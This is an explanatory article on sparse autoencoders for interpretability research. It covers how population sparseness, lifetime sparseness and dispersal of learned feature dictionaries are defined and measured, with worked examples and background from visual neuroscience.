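# Sparsity and dispersal criteria for learned feature dictionaries in interpretability research

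## What a feature dictionary is and why it is made sparse

A feature dictionary is a set of directions that researchers use to describe the internal activity of a neural network. Interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, needs a unit of description smaller than a whole layer, and single neurons have often worked poorly. Researchers therefore learn a dictionary from the network's activity, most often with a small second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and then look for a meaning for each entry. They usually require that few entries be active on any one input. "Sparse" can refer to this requirement, to how often each entry is active, or to how evenly activity spreads over the dictionary.

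### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a fixed-length list of numbers called its activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses two models, the smaller with 512 numbers per vector and the larger with 1,024. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in 512-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk about directions in that space.

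In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, so we can't interpret the network just by labelling each neuron with a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When this neuron is active, we can't tell from that alone which of the four is in the input. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to a single concept that a person can name.

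A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, such as the text being in Korean. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction, that the activation vector extends further along that direction when the feature is stronger, and that the whole vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present. A direction can span many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds support for this assumption in experiments where pushing activations along a single direction changes behaviour predictably. The survey also lists representations that are not linear at all, and treats the assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings.

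If directions need not line up with neurons, a network can have more feature directions than dimensions. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, demonstrated it in toy networks and proposed it as an explanation of polysemantic neurons. Features in superposition can interfere with each other. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, draws five feature directions in a plane, which are 72 degrees apart if spread evenly. Suppose we measure each feature by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31, and those for the other two are −0.81, so a cut-off of 0.4 correctly identifies the feature present. When features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their sum points exactly along direction 2. The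 reading for feature 2, which is absent, is then 0.62, while the readings for features 1 and 3 are only 0.19 each.

Five features therefore fit into two dimensions only if they seldom occur together. A space of hundreds of dimensions has room for very many nearly perpendicular directions, so several features can be present at once without confusion, but superposition still requires features to be sparse.

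Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and neurons can become polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues show this with a small example. A model has one neuron, either on or off, and must predict the next token from an input that carries one of four equally likely features, each calling for a different token. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the model can give the correct token probability 1 a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two of the features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. The same group had tried to train language models with sparse neurons, even allowing only one to be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic.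 They concluded that it was better to leave the model as it is and impose sparsity on a separate description of it.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a code z, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the vector:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Dz = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is a list of n numbers and z a list of m numbers. E is the encoder's matrix of weights, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so that each entry of the code is either zero or positive. The columns d₁ to dₘ of the decoder matrix D are the dictionary. One entry, meaning a direction dᵢ together with its activation zᵢ on each input, is a latent. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a large sample of activation vectors to make the following quantity small on average:

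‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the vector and its approximation. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much error the researcher will accept for a sparser code. Researchers would like to limit the number of non-zero latents, known as L0, but L0 changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. The classic SAE therefore penalizes the sum of the latents' absolute values, known as L1, instead. Later designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. Researchers also usually fix the length of each direction at one. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction, without reducing the number of active latents.

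The dictionary normally has many more latents than the vector it describes has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents closely. For a model of about two billion parameters, a representative dictionary has 32,768 latents for a vector of 2,304 dimensions, or roughly 14 latents per dimension. In 2024 OpenAI trained a dictionary for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, many of them hard to understand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts*.

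Many papers also call the dictionary's latents "features", which obscures the question of whether they match the features the network represents. A latent may match one of those features, cover part of one, blend two, or correspond to nothing the network represents.

### Why reconstruction alone does not settle the dictionary

In a simple example, each data point has two numbers. Some points, such as (3, 0), lie on the horizontal axis, and the rest, such as (0, 2), lie on the vertical axis, as they would if the data had two features that never occurred together. One dictionary has the two axes as its directions. Another has the same two directions turned by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). For now, codes may contain negative numbers.

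| Point | Code on the true axes | Sum of absolute values | Code on the rotated axes | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | (2.12, −2.12) | 4.24 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 | (1.41, 1.41) | 2.83 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every point exactly, as does a dictionary at any other angle, so more data of the same sort would not help to choose between them. But only the true axes give meaningful latents, because on the rotated axes both latents are active on every point, whichever feature is present. The same problem arises in any number of dimensions. For any rotation R, with transpose Rᵀ, (DRᵀ)(Rz) = Dz, so rotating the dictionary directions and the code together leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

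Sparsity breaks the tie between the true axes and rotated ones. Each point has one non-zero entry on the true axes and two at every other angle, except after quarter turns, which only swap the axes or flip their signs. In this example, the L1 penalty is also lowest on the true axes. At angle θ, the penalty for a point at distance r from the origin is r(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which equals r on the true axes and rises to 1.41r at 45 degrees. A penalty on the squares of the activations would not distinguish between angles, because the squares add up to r² at every angle.

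A real SAE cannot produce the −2.12 in the table, because ReLU activations are never negative. This hardly matters when there are more latents than dimensions, because the dictionary can include the opposite of a direction as another entry, and the rotated code can then be written with two positive numbers. The extra latents also add to the ambiguity. With 32,768 latents and 2,304 dimensions, the code can change along at least 30,464 dimensions without affecting the reconstruction, even if the dictionary is fixed. Recovering the code then means inferring 32,768 activations from 2,304 numbers, which, as Bricken and colleagues point out, is possible only because the activations are sparse.

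The argument holds only if the features occur separately. If both features were always present in equal strength, every data point would lie on the diagonal. A single latent along the diagonal would then have a sparsity penalty of 1.41, compared with 2 for the two true axes, and the sparser dictionary would fuse two features into one. Zhao argues more generally that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions. The classical guarantees for sparse coding also require that the directions overlap little and that the dictionary is already known, whereas an SAE has to learn it. Barez and colleagues think high overlap is likely unavoidable in large language models. Sparsity is therefore a good reason to prefer one dictionary over its rotations, but a weaker reason to believe that the network itself uses that dictionary.

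### How the method entered interpretability

Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers were learning sparse dictionaries for images in the 1990s. *Toy Models of Superposition* prompted the work in interpretability, and the first relevant response was a 2022 interim report by researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They made artificial activation vectors from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, with some features more common than others and some correlated. A one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the directions, which slightly surprised the researchers. It worked over an almost tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries from one to eight times the true size. When the penalty was too low, the autoencoder reconstructed the vectors well but recovered the directions poorly, as the two-dimensional case suggests. The researchers also tested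 a small language model, where nobody knows the true directions, but the results differed enough from those on the toy data that they drew no firm conclusion.

Two papers applied the method to language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small models and scored the latents automatically. Another language model wrote a description of each latent from sample texts, then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The latents scored well above neurons, random directions and the directions from two standard statistical decompositions, but this advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer. They also compared sparse dictionaries with one trained without a sparsity penalty. The sparse dictionaries let them shift the model's answer on a test task by a given amount while editing fewer latents, although heavier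 penalties reduced accuracy and limited how close the edited model could get to the target. A few weeks later Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study of a single layer, arguing that the typical latent was interpretable and that some latents had causal effects that no single neuron had.

### Present use and present doubts

SAEs are now a standard tool. Anthropic used one on Claude Mythos Preview (*System Card*, 2026). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on those methods, the company trained the SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and picked out latents that influenced behaviour, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". Other uses range from classifying text to improving multilingual search. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews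 138 studies on language alone.

Their survey also reports disappointing results. In one benchmark of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, a direction computed straight from the activation vectors scored 84.5 and one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE, but a researcher who only wanted to steer the model would have little reason to train one. Barez and colleagues report a more basic problem: two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their latents, though they should share far more if each were a faithful inventory of the network's features.

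On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire disputed the premise, which he had helped to establish, that neurons often respond to several unrelated patterns. He argued that most neurons have one main job, and that those that look like a jumble usually began with one pattern and came to respond to related ones, such as a neuron that responded to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives his preliminary estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have a single meaning. It also reports the reply of Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

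Nanda's complaint has some force for the older model GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* compares the 1.7% of neurons interpreted in 2023 with about 70% of a random sample of 500 now. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* records that the old figure counted neurons for which a short explanation captured more than half of the variance in activity. The newer test, "one main meaning", sounds easier. Even if Cammarata is right, his claim covers only neurons. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, and no operation there singles out the individual axes as natural units.

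### Faithful, interpretable, useful

Much of the disagreement comes from judging dictionaries by different standards. Faithfulness is how well a dictionary describes what the model represents and computes. A common check, described in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), is to feed the reconstruction x̂ into the rest of the model in place of x and see how the predictions change. Interpretability is whether people can say what a latent responds to, and whether their description holds for texts they have not seen. Usefulness is how well a dictionary does at a task, such as steering or classification, compared with other methods.

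Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the others. A latent can have a clear label and play no part in the behaviour someone wants to explain. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which editing an activation changed the model's answer through a previously dormant route, so the edit's success was no evidence of how the model normally reached its answer. A complete description of what the model does could be too large for anyone to read. According to Zhao, a heavier sparsity penalty can also make latents look cleaner while discarding information that the model uses.

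## Three properties of a code: population sparseness, lifetime sparseness and dispersal

Suppose we write a dictionary's activations on a sample of inputs as a table, with one row for each input and one column for each latent. Each row is the code for one input. Population sparseness means that each row has few non-zero entries, so few latents are active on any one input. Lifetime sparseness means that each column has few non-zero entries, so each latent is active on few inputs. Dispersal means that the columns have similar amounts of activity, so no latent dominates and none is idle.

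The terms come from neuroscience, where the rows are often images shown to an animal and the columns are neurons. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) write in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli* that earlier studies tended to treat the two kinds of sparseness as interchangeable, and they credit Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with pointing out the difference. Some papers call lifetime sparseness "selectivity", and some call dispersal "distributedness".

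In *Sparse Filtering* (2011), Ngiam, Koh and colleagues stated all three properties as design goals for a learning algorithm. They wanted population sparseness because an image contains only a few of the many possible objects, and lifetime sparseness because a latent that fires on few examples helps tell examples apart. They included dispersal to guard against codes in which the same latents are always active, but did not think it strictly necessary for a good code.

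### Three small tables

Each of the following tables has four inputs, four latents and four ones. Each row represents an input, and the row 1 0 0 0 means that only latent 1 is active on that input.

| Input | Diagonal table | Full-column table | Full-row table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

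The code in the diagonal table has all three properties. Each input activates only one latent, each latent fires on only one input, and all four latents are equally active.

The full-column table has population sparseness, since each input again activates one latent. But latent 1 fires on every input and the other three are dead, so the code lacks lifetime sparseness and dispersal. All four inputs have the same code, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

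In the full-row table, each latent fires exactly once, so the code has lifetime sparseness and perfect dispersal. Population sparseness fails because input 1 activates the whole dictionary. The other three inputs have empty codes, so they cannot be told apart.

Dispersal rules out dead latents, but lifetime sparseness does not, because a latent that never fires counts as active on few inputs. A code can therefore have both kinds of sparseness without dispersal. For example, suppose a code has 100 latents and exactly one is active on each of 1,000 inputs. If 50 latents fire on 20 inputs each and the other 50 never fire, each input activates 1% of the dictionary and no latent fires on more than 2% of inputs, but half of the dictionary is never used.

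### Why averages cannot separate the two kinds of sparseness

Let a table have N inputs, m latents and K non-zero entries. The mean L0, or average number of active latents per input, is K/N. The firing density of a latent is the number of non-zero entries in its column divided by N. Adding up the densities of all the latents gives K/N, and dividing by m gives their mean, K/(Nm). Therefore

mean L0 / m = mean firing density

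This holds for every table, regardless of how the code was trained. All three small tables have a mean L0 of 1 and a mean density of ¼.

An SAE with 32,768 latents and a mean L0 of 64 must have a mean firing density of 64/32,768, or about 0.2%. Every latent might fire on one token in 512, or 64 latents might fire on every token while the other 32,704 are dead. The mean L0 and mean density are the same in both cases, so reporting a low mean density alongside a low mean L0 adds no evidence of lifetime sparseness. Mean density also falls when the dictionary grows and L0 stays the same, even if all the new latents are dead.

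The identity does limit how many latents can be dense. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses "dense" for latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens. With a mean L0 of 64, the densities add up to 64, so fewer than 640 latents can be dense. That is under 2% of the dictionary, but those latents could still account for nearly all the activity.

To separate the properties we need the whole distribution of L0 over inputs and the whole distribution of firing density over latents.

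| | Diagonal | Full column | Full row |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 of the four inputs | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Density of the four latents | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

The L0 values identify the full-row table and the densities identify the full-column table, but neither list shows which latents fire together. Suppose latents 1 and 2 both fire on inputs 1 and 2, and latents 3 and 4 both fire on inputs 3 and 4. Then every input has an L0 of 2, every latent has a density of ½, and the code is perfectly dispersed, but two of the four latents are duplicates.

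This happened on a larger scale in a simulation by Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*. They trained 256 model neurons on photographs, first independently and then with each neuron's response divided by a signal that grew with the activity of the whole group. The independent neurons mostly learned the same few patterns. Their average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24, compared with 0.073 for the interacting neurons. Yet the independent neurons had higher dispersal, which Willmore and colleagues attribute to their redundancy. Latents can therefore be evenly used even when they all represent the same feature.

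### Measures of sparseness

Most measures of sparseness are formulas for how unequal a list of numbers is. Such a formula measures population sparseness when applied to a row and lifetime sparseness when applied to a column. It can also measure dispersal when applied to the column totals, but a higher value then means less dispersal, because dispersal requires the totals to be equal.

For a list of n non-negative numbers r₁ to rₙ, with mean r̄ and standard deviation s, the common measures are:

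- L0 = the number of non-zero entries
- Treves–Rolls index: a = r̄² / (mean of the rᵢ²)
- Vinje–Gallant index: S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)
- L1/L2 ratio: q = (r₁ + … + rₙ) / √(r₁² + … + rₙ²)
- Hoyer's measure: H = (√n − q) / (√n − 1)
- Gini coefficient: G = (sum of |rᵢ − rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²r̄)
- Kurtosis: k = (mean of ((rᵢ − r̄)/s)⁴) − 3

The following values are for lists of four entries that are either 0 or 1.

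| Measure | One active | Two active | Three active | All four active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Treves–Rolls | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Vinje–Gallant | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| L1/L2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Hoyer | 1 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Gini | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | −0.67 | −2 | −0.67 | undefined |

In the diagonal table, every row and every column has one active entry. In the full-column table, every row has one active entry, and all four entries in the column for latent 1 are active. In the full-row table, every column has one active entry, and all four entries in the first row are active.

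Every measure except L0 divides by zero on an empty row or a dead latent, so these cases need a convention, and the choice can greatly change the result. In the full-column table, leaving out the three dead latents gives an average lifetime Vinje–Gallant index of 0, while counting them as perfectly sparse gives 0.75.

#### L0 and the ratio measures

L0 is easy to understand but ignores how strong each activation is, so the lists (10, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (10, 10, 10, 10) both have an L0 of 4. Zennaro and Chen (2016), in *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering*, consider L0 impractical because many algorithms rarely produce exact zeros. SAEs with ReLU activations do produce exact zeros, so this objection applies less to them.

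The Treves–Rolls index, commonly used in neuroscience, accounts for activation strength. When entries are only 0 or 1, it equals the active share, L0/n. For other lists, the index multiplied by n (na) gives an effective number of active entries, which is 1.01 for the first list above and 4 for the second. However, many weak activations can have little effect on the index, even if the model depends on them.

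The Vinje–Gallant index reverses the Treves–Rolls scale so that higher values mean sparser codes. The L1/L2 ratio equals √(na), as Ngiam and colleagues point out in slightly different terms, and Hoyer's measure rescales that ratio to run from 0 to 1. All four measures therefore rank lists of the same length identically by sparseness, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Hoyer introduced his measure in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004) to set the sparseness of a decomposition in advance. Multiplying every entry by the same number leaves the measure unchanged, which is not true of the L1 norm alone. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses it for this reason, though the paper acknowledges that it arguably measures skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, instead of sparsity.

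#### The Gini coefficient

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria and found that only the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, met them all. Several of the criteria are named as if the entries were people's wealth. "Robin Hood" requires that moving an amount from a larger entry to a smaller one makes the list less sparse. In the formal version in *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016), the amount must be less than half the difference between the two entries, so the smaller cannot overtake the larger. L0 fails this criterion because it is 2 for both (5, 1, 0, 0) and (4, 2, 0, 0).

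The "cloning" criterion requires that joining two copies of a list leave its sparseness unchanged. The Gini coefficient is 0.75 for both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), while Hoyer's measure falls from 1 to 0.77. This matters when comparing dictionaries of different sizes, where the same share of active latents should presumably get the same score. The other criteria concern rescaling every entry, adding the same amount to every entry, and making one entry very large.

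The sixth criterion, "Babies", requires that adding zeros to a list makes it sparser. This is reasonable for lists in general but awkward for dictionaries. Adding four dead latents to the diagonal table raises the Gini coefficient of every row from 0.75 to 0.875, even though the dictionary describes the inputs in the same way. Researchers should therefore leave out dead latents, or at least count them separately, before comparing population sparseness.

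The Gini coefficient of the column totals is 0 for the diagonal and full-row tables and 0.75 for the full-column table. A high coefficient is therefore desirable within a row, where it indicates sparseness, but undesirable in the column totals, where it indicates poor dispersal.

#### Kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare extreme values. A normal distribution scores 0, and one with mostly small values and a few very large ones scores high. Lehky and colleagues used kurtosis as their main measure, and it has been popular in theoretical work.

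When activations are either on or off, with a share p of them on, kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a latent that fires on 99% of inputs has the same kurtosis as one that fires on 1%. The length of the list also limits kurtosis, since one active entry gives −0.67 in a list of four and 95 in a list of 100.

Kurtosis computed over a latent's lifetime carries no information about population sparseness. If we shuffle the entries within each column of a table independently, every latent keeps the same set of activations, and so the same kurtosis, but the rows can change from one active latent each to the pattern of the full-row table. The same is true of any other measure computed one column at a time. Shuffling within each row preserves population sparseness but can change lifetime sparseness. Ngiam and colleagues cite Willmore and Tolhurst for the finding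 that the two kinds of sparseness are not necessarily correlated in practice.

Kurtosis can mislead even when we compute it on rows. Lehky and colleagues imagine 99 neurons that fire at 10 spikes per second to every image and one that fires at 100 to every image. The population's kurtosis is 95 for each image, which suggests extreme sparseness even though no neuron distinguishes one image from another. The Vinje–Gallant index for the same responses is lower, at 0.41. Lehky and colleagues correct for this by dividing each neuron's responses by its own mean before measuring population sparseness. All the responses in the example then equal 1, and the apparent sparseness disappears. The result depends on the divisor, however, and in their simulations dividing by other summaries of a neuron's activity could raise or lower the measured sparseness.

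#### Entropy of usage and other measures of dispersal

To measure dispersal directly, let pⱼ be latent j's share of all the activity in the table. The entropy of usage is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₘ log₂ pₘ)

with terms for dead latents counted as zero. It is highest, at log₂ m, when all latents have equal shares. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of latents in use.

| | Diagonal | Full column | Full row |
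|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of activity | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| Entropy of usage | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective number of latents | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A table of all ones would also score 2 bits, so usage entropy does not measure either kind of sparseness. It also does not detect duplicate latents.

Some authors measure dispersal through variation instead. Zennaro and Chen take the variance of the latents' total activations, which is 0 for the diagonal and full-row tables and 3 for the full-column table. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst take the standard deviation of each neuron's responses, divide by the largest one and add up the results. The diagonal and full-row tables score 4, the maximum. The full-column table has no score, because a latent that is always on at the same strength has a standard deviation of zero, as a dead one does, so the largest standard deviation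 is zero and the division is undefined.

A separate measure of dispersal is useful because sparseness may not distinguish very different codes. In *A comparison of natural-image-based models of simple-cell coding*, Willmore, Watters and Tolhurst compared Olshausen and Field's sparse code for images with principal components analysis, which concentrates as much variance as possible in its first few directions. The sparse code was only somewhat sparser, so they needed a measure of dispersal to tell the two apart clearly. They also found that both sparseness and dispersal changed with how the images were preprocessed, so scores from different pipelines are hard to compare.

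### Sparse filtering: one objective for all three

Ngiam and colleagues designed sparse filtering to produce all three properties from a single objective. Their own tables have latents as rows and inputs as columns. With inputs as rows, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a random list of weights wⱼ for each latent.
2. For every input x and latent j, compute the activation |wⱼ · x|. In practice the algorithm uses √(10⁻⁸ + (wⱼ · x)²), which is almost the same but never exactly zero.
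3. Divide each column by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Every latent now has the same total squared activity, which is how Ngiam and colleagues define high dispersal.
4. Divide each row by its length, so that the squared entries in every row add up to 1.
5. Add up all the entries in the table, change the weights to make this sum smaller, and return to step 2.

After step 4, the sum of each row equals the L1/L2 ratio of that row after step 3. This ratio ranges from 1, when a single latent is active, to √m, when all m latents are equally active, so minimizing it favours population sparseness. Step 4 also makes latents compete, because raising the activation of one lowers the normalized activations of the others in that row.

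If step 2 produced the diagonal table, the divisions in steps 3 and 4 would leave it almost unchanged, and its four rows would add up to 4, the lowest possible total. In the full-row table, the first row becomes four entries of ½. The other rows contain only the tiny, equal values from step 2, which step 4 also scales up to ½, so the total is 8, the highest possible. The full-column table also scores 8, because step 3 scales the entries for latent 1 down to ½ and the equal entries for the dead latents up to ½, leaving four equal values in every row. Without step 3, this table would score 4, the same as the diagonal one.

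The objective has no separate term for lifetime sparseness. Ngiam and colleagues argue that it follows from the other two properties. A population-sparse table consists mostly of zeros, and if dispersal spreads the zeros evenly, every column must contain many of them. The density identity makes this argument exact. If all latents have the same firing density, that density is L0/m, which is small when L0 is small.

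#### What keeps the code informative

Sparse filtering has no decoder or reconstruction error, so its objective doesn't directly require the code to preserve information about the input. Zennaro and Chen observe that an algorithm that optimized only for sparsity could give every input the same code with one active latent. Step 3 penalizes that solution, as the full-column table shows. But it would not penalize an algorithm that assigned inputs to latents at random in equal numbers. The resulting code would have all three properties and be just as useless.

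The way the algorithm computes activations prevents this. Zennaro and Chen prove that two inputs pointing in nearly the same direction receive nearly the same code, so the algorithm cannot assign codes arbitrarily. They also prove that all multiples of an input, including its exact opposite, receive the same code. Sparse filtering therefore discards the strength and sign of the input, so it cannot replace an SAE when the aim is to reconstruct activation vectors.

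#### How well it worked

Ngiam and colleagues trained the algorithm on small patches of natural images, and the latents came to detect edges, as they do in other sparse methods. On STL-10, a set of images in ten categories, a simple classifier was 53.5% accurate using the learned latents and 31.8% accurate using raw pixels. The same architecture with random weights reached 50.2%, so learning contributed only about three percentage points. Most of the improvement over raw pixels came from the rest of the design, including the divisions.

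In *Compute Less to Get More*, Lederer and Guadarrama (2015) write out the two divisions explicitly and find it far from obvious that minimizing the sum gives a sparse result. On CIFAR-10, another image set, classification accuracy on test data peaked after about 20 rounds of optimization and then fell steadily. Stopping early raised accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5% with 243 latents and from 58.2% to 63.8% with 486. The experiment tracked a different property of the table, so it cannot show that sparseness caused the decline.

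### Strong lifetime sparsity

The argument that lifetime sparseness follows from the other two properties requires latents to fire equally often, but step 3 only equalizes their squared activity. Consider 100 inputs and 101 latents. Latent 1 fires on every input at strength 1, and each of the others fires on its own single input at strength 10. Every latent has a mean squared activation of 1, so dispersal is perfect by Ngiam and colleagues' definition. Each input activates only two latents, yet latent 1 has a firing density of 100%, so it is not lifetime sparse. The sparse filtering objective hardly penalizes this, since each row scores about 1.1 on a scale from 1 (sparsest) to 10. Entropy of usage also depends on how we measure activity, giving an effective number of latents of 101 for squared activation and 20 for firing counts.

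Ngiam and colleagues did find lifetime sparseness in the latents they trained, so the gap may not matter often. Romero, Radeva and Gatta (2014), in *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning*, closed the gap with a stricter definition. Strong lifetime sparsity requires every latent to be either fully active or inactive, and every latent to be active on the same number of inputs, which rules out dead latents. They pair it with strong population sparsity, which requires exactly one active latent per input. The diagonal table meets both requirements, as does any reordering of its rows. Strong lifetime sparsity is not enough by itself, because the full-row table also has it, and so does a table in which every latent is always active.

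To train a network towards this ideal, Romero and colleagues construct a target table from the network's current activations, which lie between 0 and 1. For each input in turn, they subtract a handicap from each latent's activation and mark the latent with the highest result as active. They then increase that latent's handicap by slightly more than m/N, where m is the number of latents and N the number of inputs. A latent that has been marked active for its quota of N/m inputs therefore has a handicap of just over 1 and is no longer selected. They then adjust the network's weights to bring its activations closer to the target table, and repeat the process with the inputs in a new order.

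Their method reached 56.6% classification accuracy on STL-10 with 1,600 latents, three points above the published figure for sparse filtering with the same patch size and number of latents. They take this as evidence that enforcing both kinds of sparseness helps. But the two methods differ in more than their definitions of sparseness, and accuracy does not measure whether a person could interpret the latents.

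Equal use also causes problems when features are not equally common. With 1,600 latents and one active per input, each latent must cover exactly 1/1,600 of the data. If half of the inputs contained only blank sky, about 800 latents would have to share that one feature. A feature found on one input in 16,000 would have to share its latent with other features. In language, some words and topics are thousands of times more common than others, so the strictest form of dispersal would split common features and merge rare ones.

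## How sparse and dispersed neural activity in the brain is

Neuroscientists proposed that the brain uses sparse and dispersed codes long before anyone trained a dictionary on a language model. Most of the evidence comes from the visual cortex, especially its first stage, the primary visual cortex or V1. A V1 neuron responds to patterns in one small part of the visual field, called its receptive field, and typically responds most strongly to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. Neurons in later stages, including V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, respond to more complex shapes and to objects.

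### Why a code might be sparse

In 1961 Horace Barlow argued for what is now called efficient coding, the idea that the senses should convey a given signal with as few spikes (the electrical pulses neurons use to signal) as possible. Spikes use energy, and a spike that repeats what other neurons already convey adds no information. But there is a limit to how few neurons can respond to each signal. Vinje and Gallant describe two extremes in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*. In a dense code, neurons respond to most images, so each response carries little information. In a local code, neurons are so selective that the brain would need an implausibly large number of them.

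David Field brought dispersal into the theory in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994). He contrasted sparse distributed codes with compact codes, which describe images with as few neurons as possible. In a sparse distributed code, every neuron is equally likely to respond over the whole range of images, but unlikely to respond to any particular image. The equal likelihood is dispersal, and the low likelihood gives both kinds of sparseness. Field proposed kurtosis as the signature of such a code, although kurtosis does not measure dispersal.

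Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, built a model that learns such a code from photographs. It describes a small patch of an image, x, as a weighted sum of learned patterns, Dz, just as an SAE describes an activation vector. Training makes the following quantity small on average:

‖x − Dz‖² + λ(S(z₁) + S(z₂) + … + S(zₘ))

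One choice for the penalty S is log(1 + z²), which grows more slowly as z² increases. A single weight of 2 gives a penalty of 1.61, while two weights of 1.41, whose squares add up to the same total, give 2.20. The penalty therefore favors explaining a patch with one strong pattern over two moderate ones. The model has no encoder, so it must search for the best code for each patch separately.

The formula sums the penalty over every patch and every pattern without distinguishing population sparseness from lifetime sparseness, and it has no term that rewards dispersal. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* explains that "sparse" here meant that a weight took very small or very large values more often than a normally distributed number would. This definition describes one weight over many images, which is lifetime sparseness.

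The learned patterns looked like the receptive fields of simple cells, a common type of V1 neuron. Each pattern covered a small area, had a particular angle and contained stripes of a limited range of widths. Good reconstruction alone does not produce this result, as Olshausen and Field (1996) show in another paper, where principal components analysis fails to produce a full set of such patterns. Berkes, White and Fiser acknowledge in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that sparse coding models have also predicted how receptive fields change when experimenters alter what young animals see.

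So sparseness, combined with the statistics of photographs, is enough to produce patterns much like those that V1 neurons prefer. This does not show that V1 acquired its receptive fields by maximizing sparseness, because sparse filtering also learns edges with a different objective. The match is also inexact. According to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, Ringach found important differences between macaque simple cells and the patterns learned by independent component analysis, a closely related method. A later model in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* accounts for more of the variety in real receptive fields. These comparisons all concern the shapes of receptive fields, so we need recordings to find out how many neurons are active at once.

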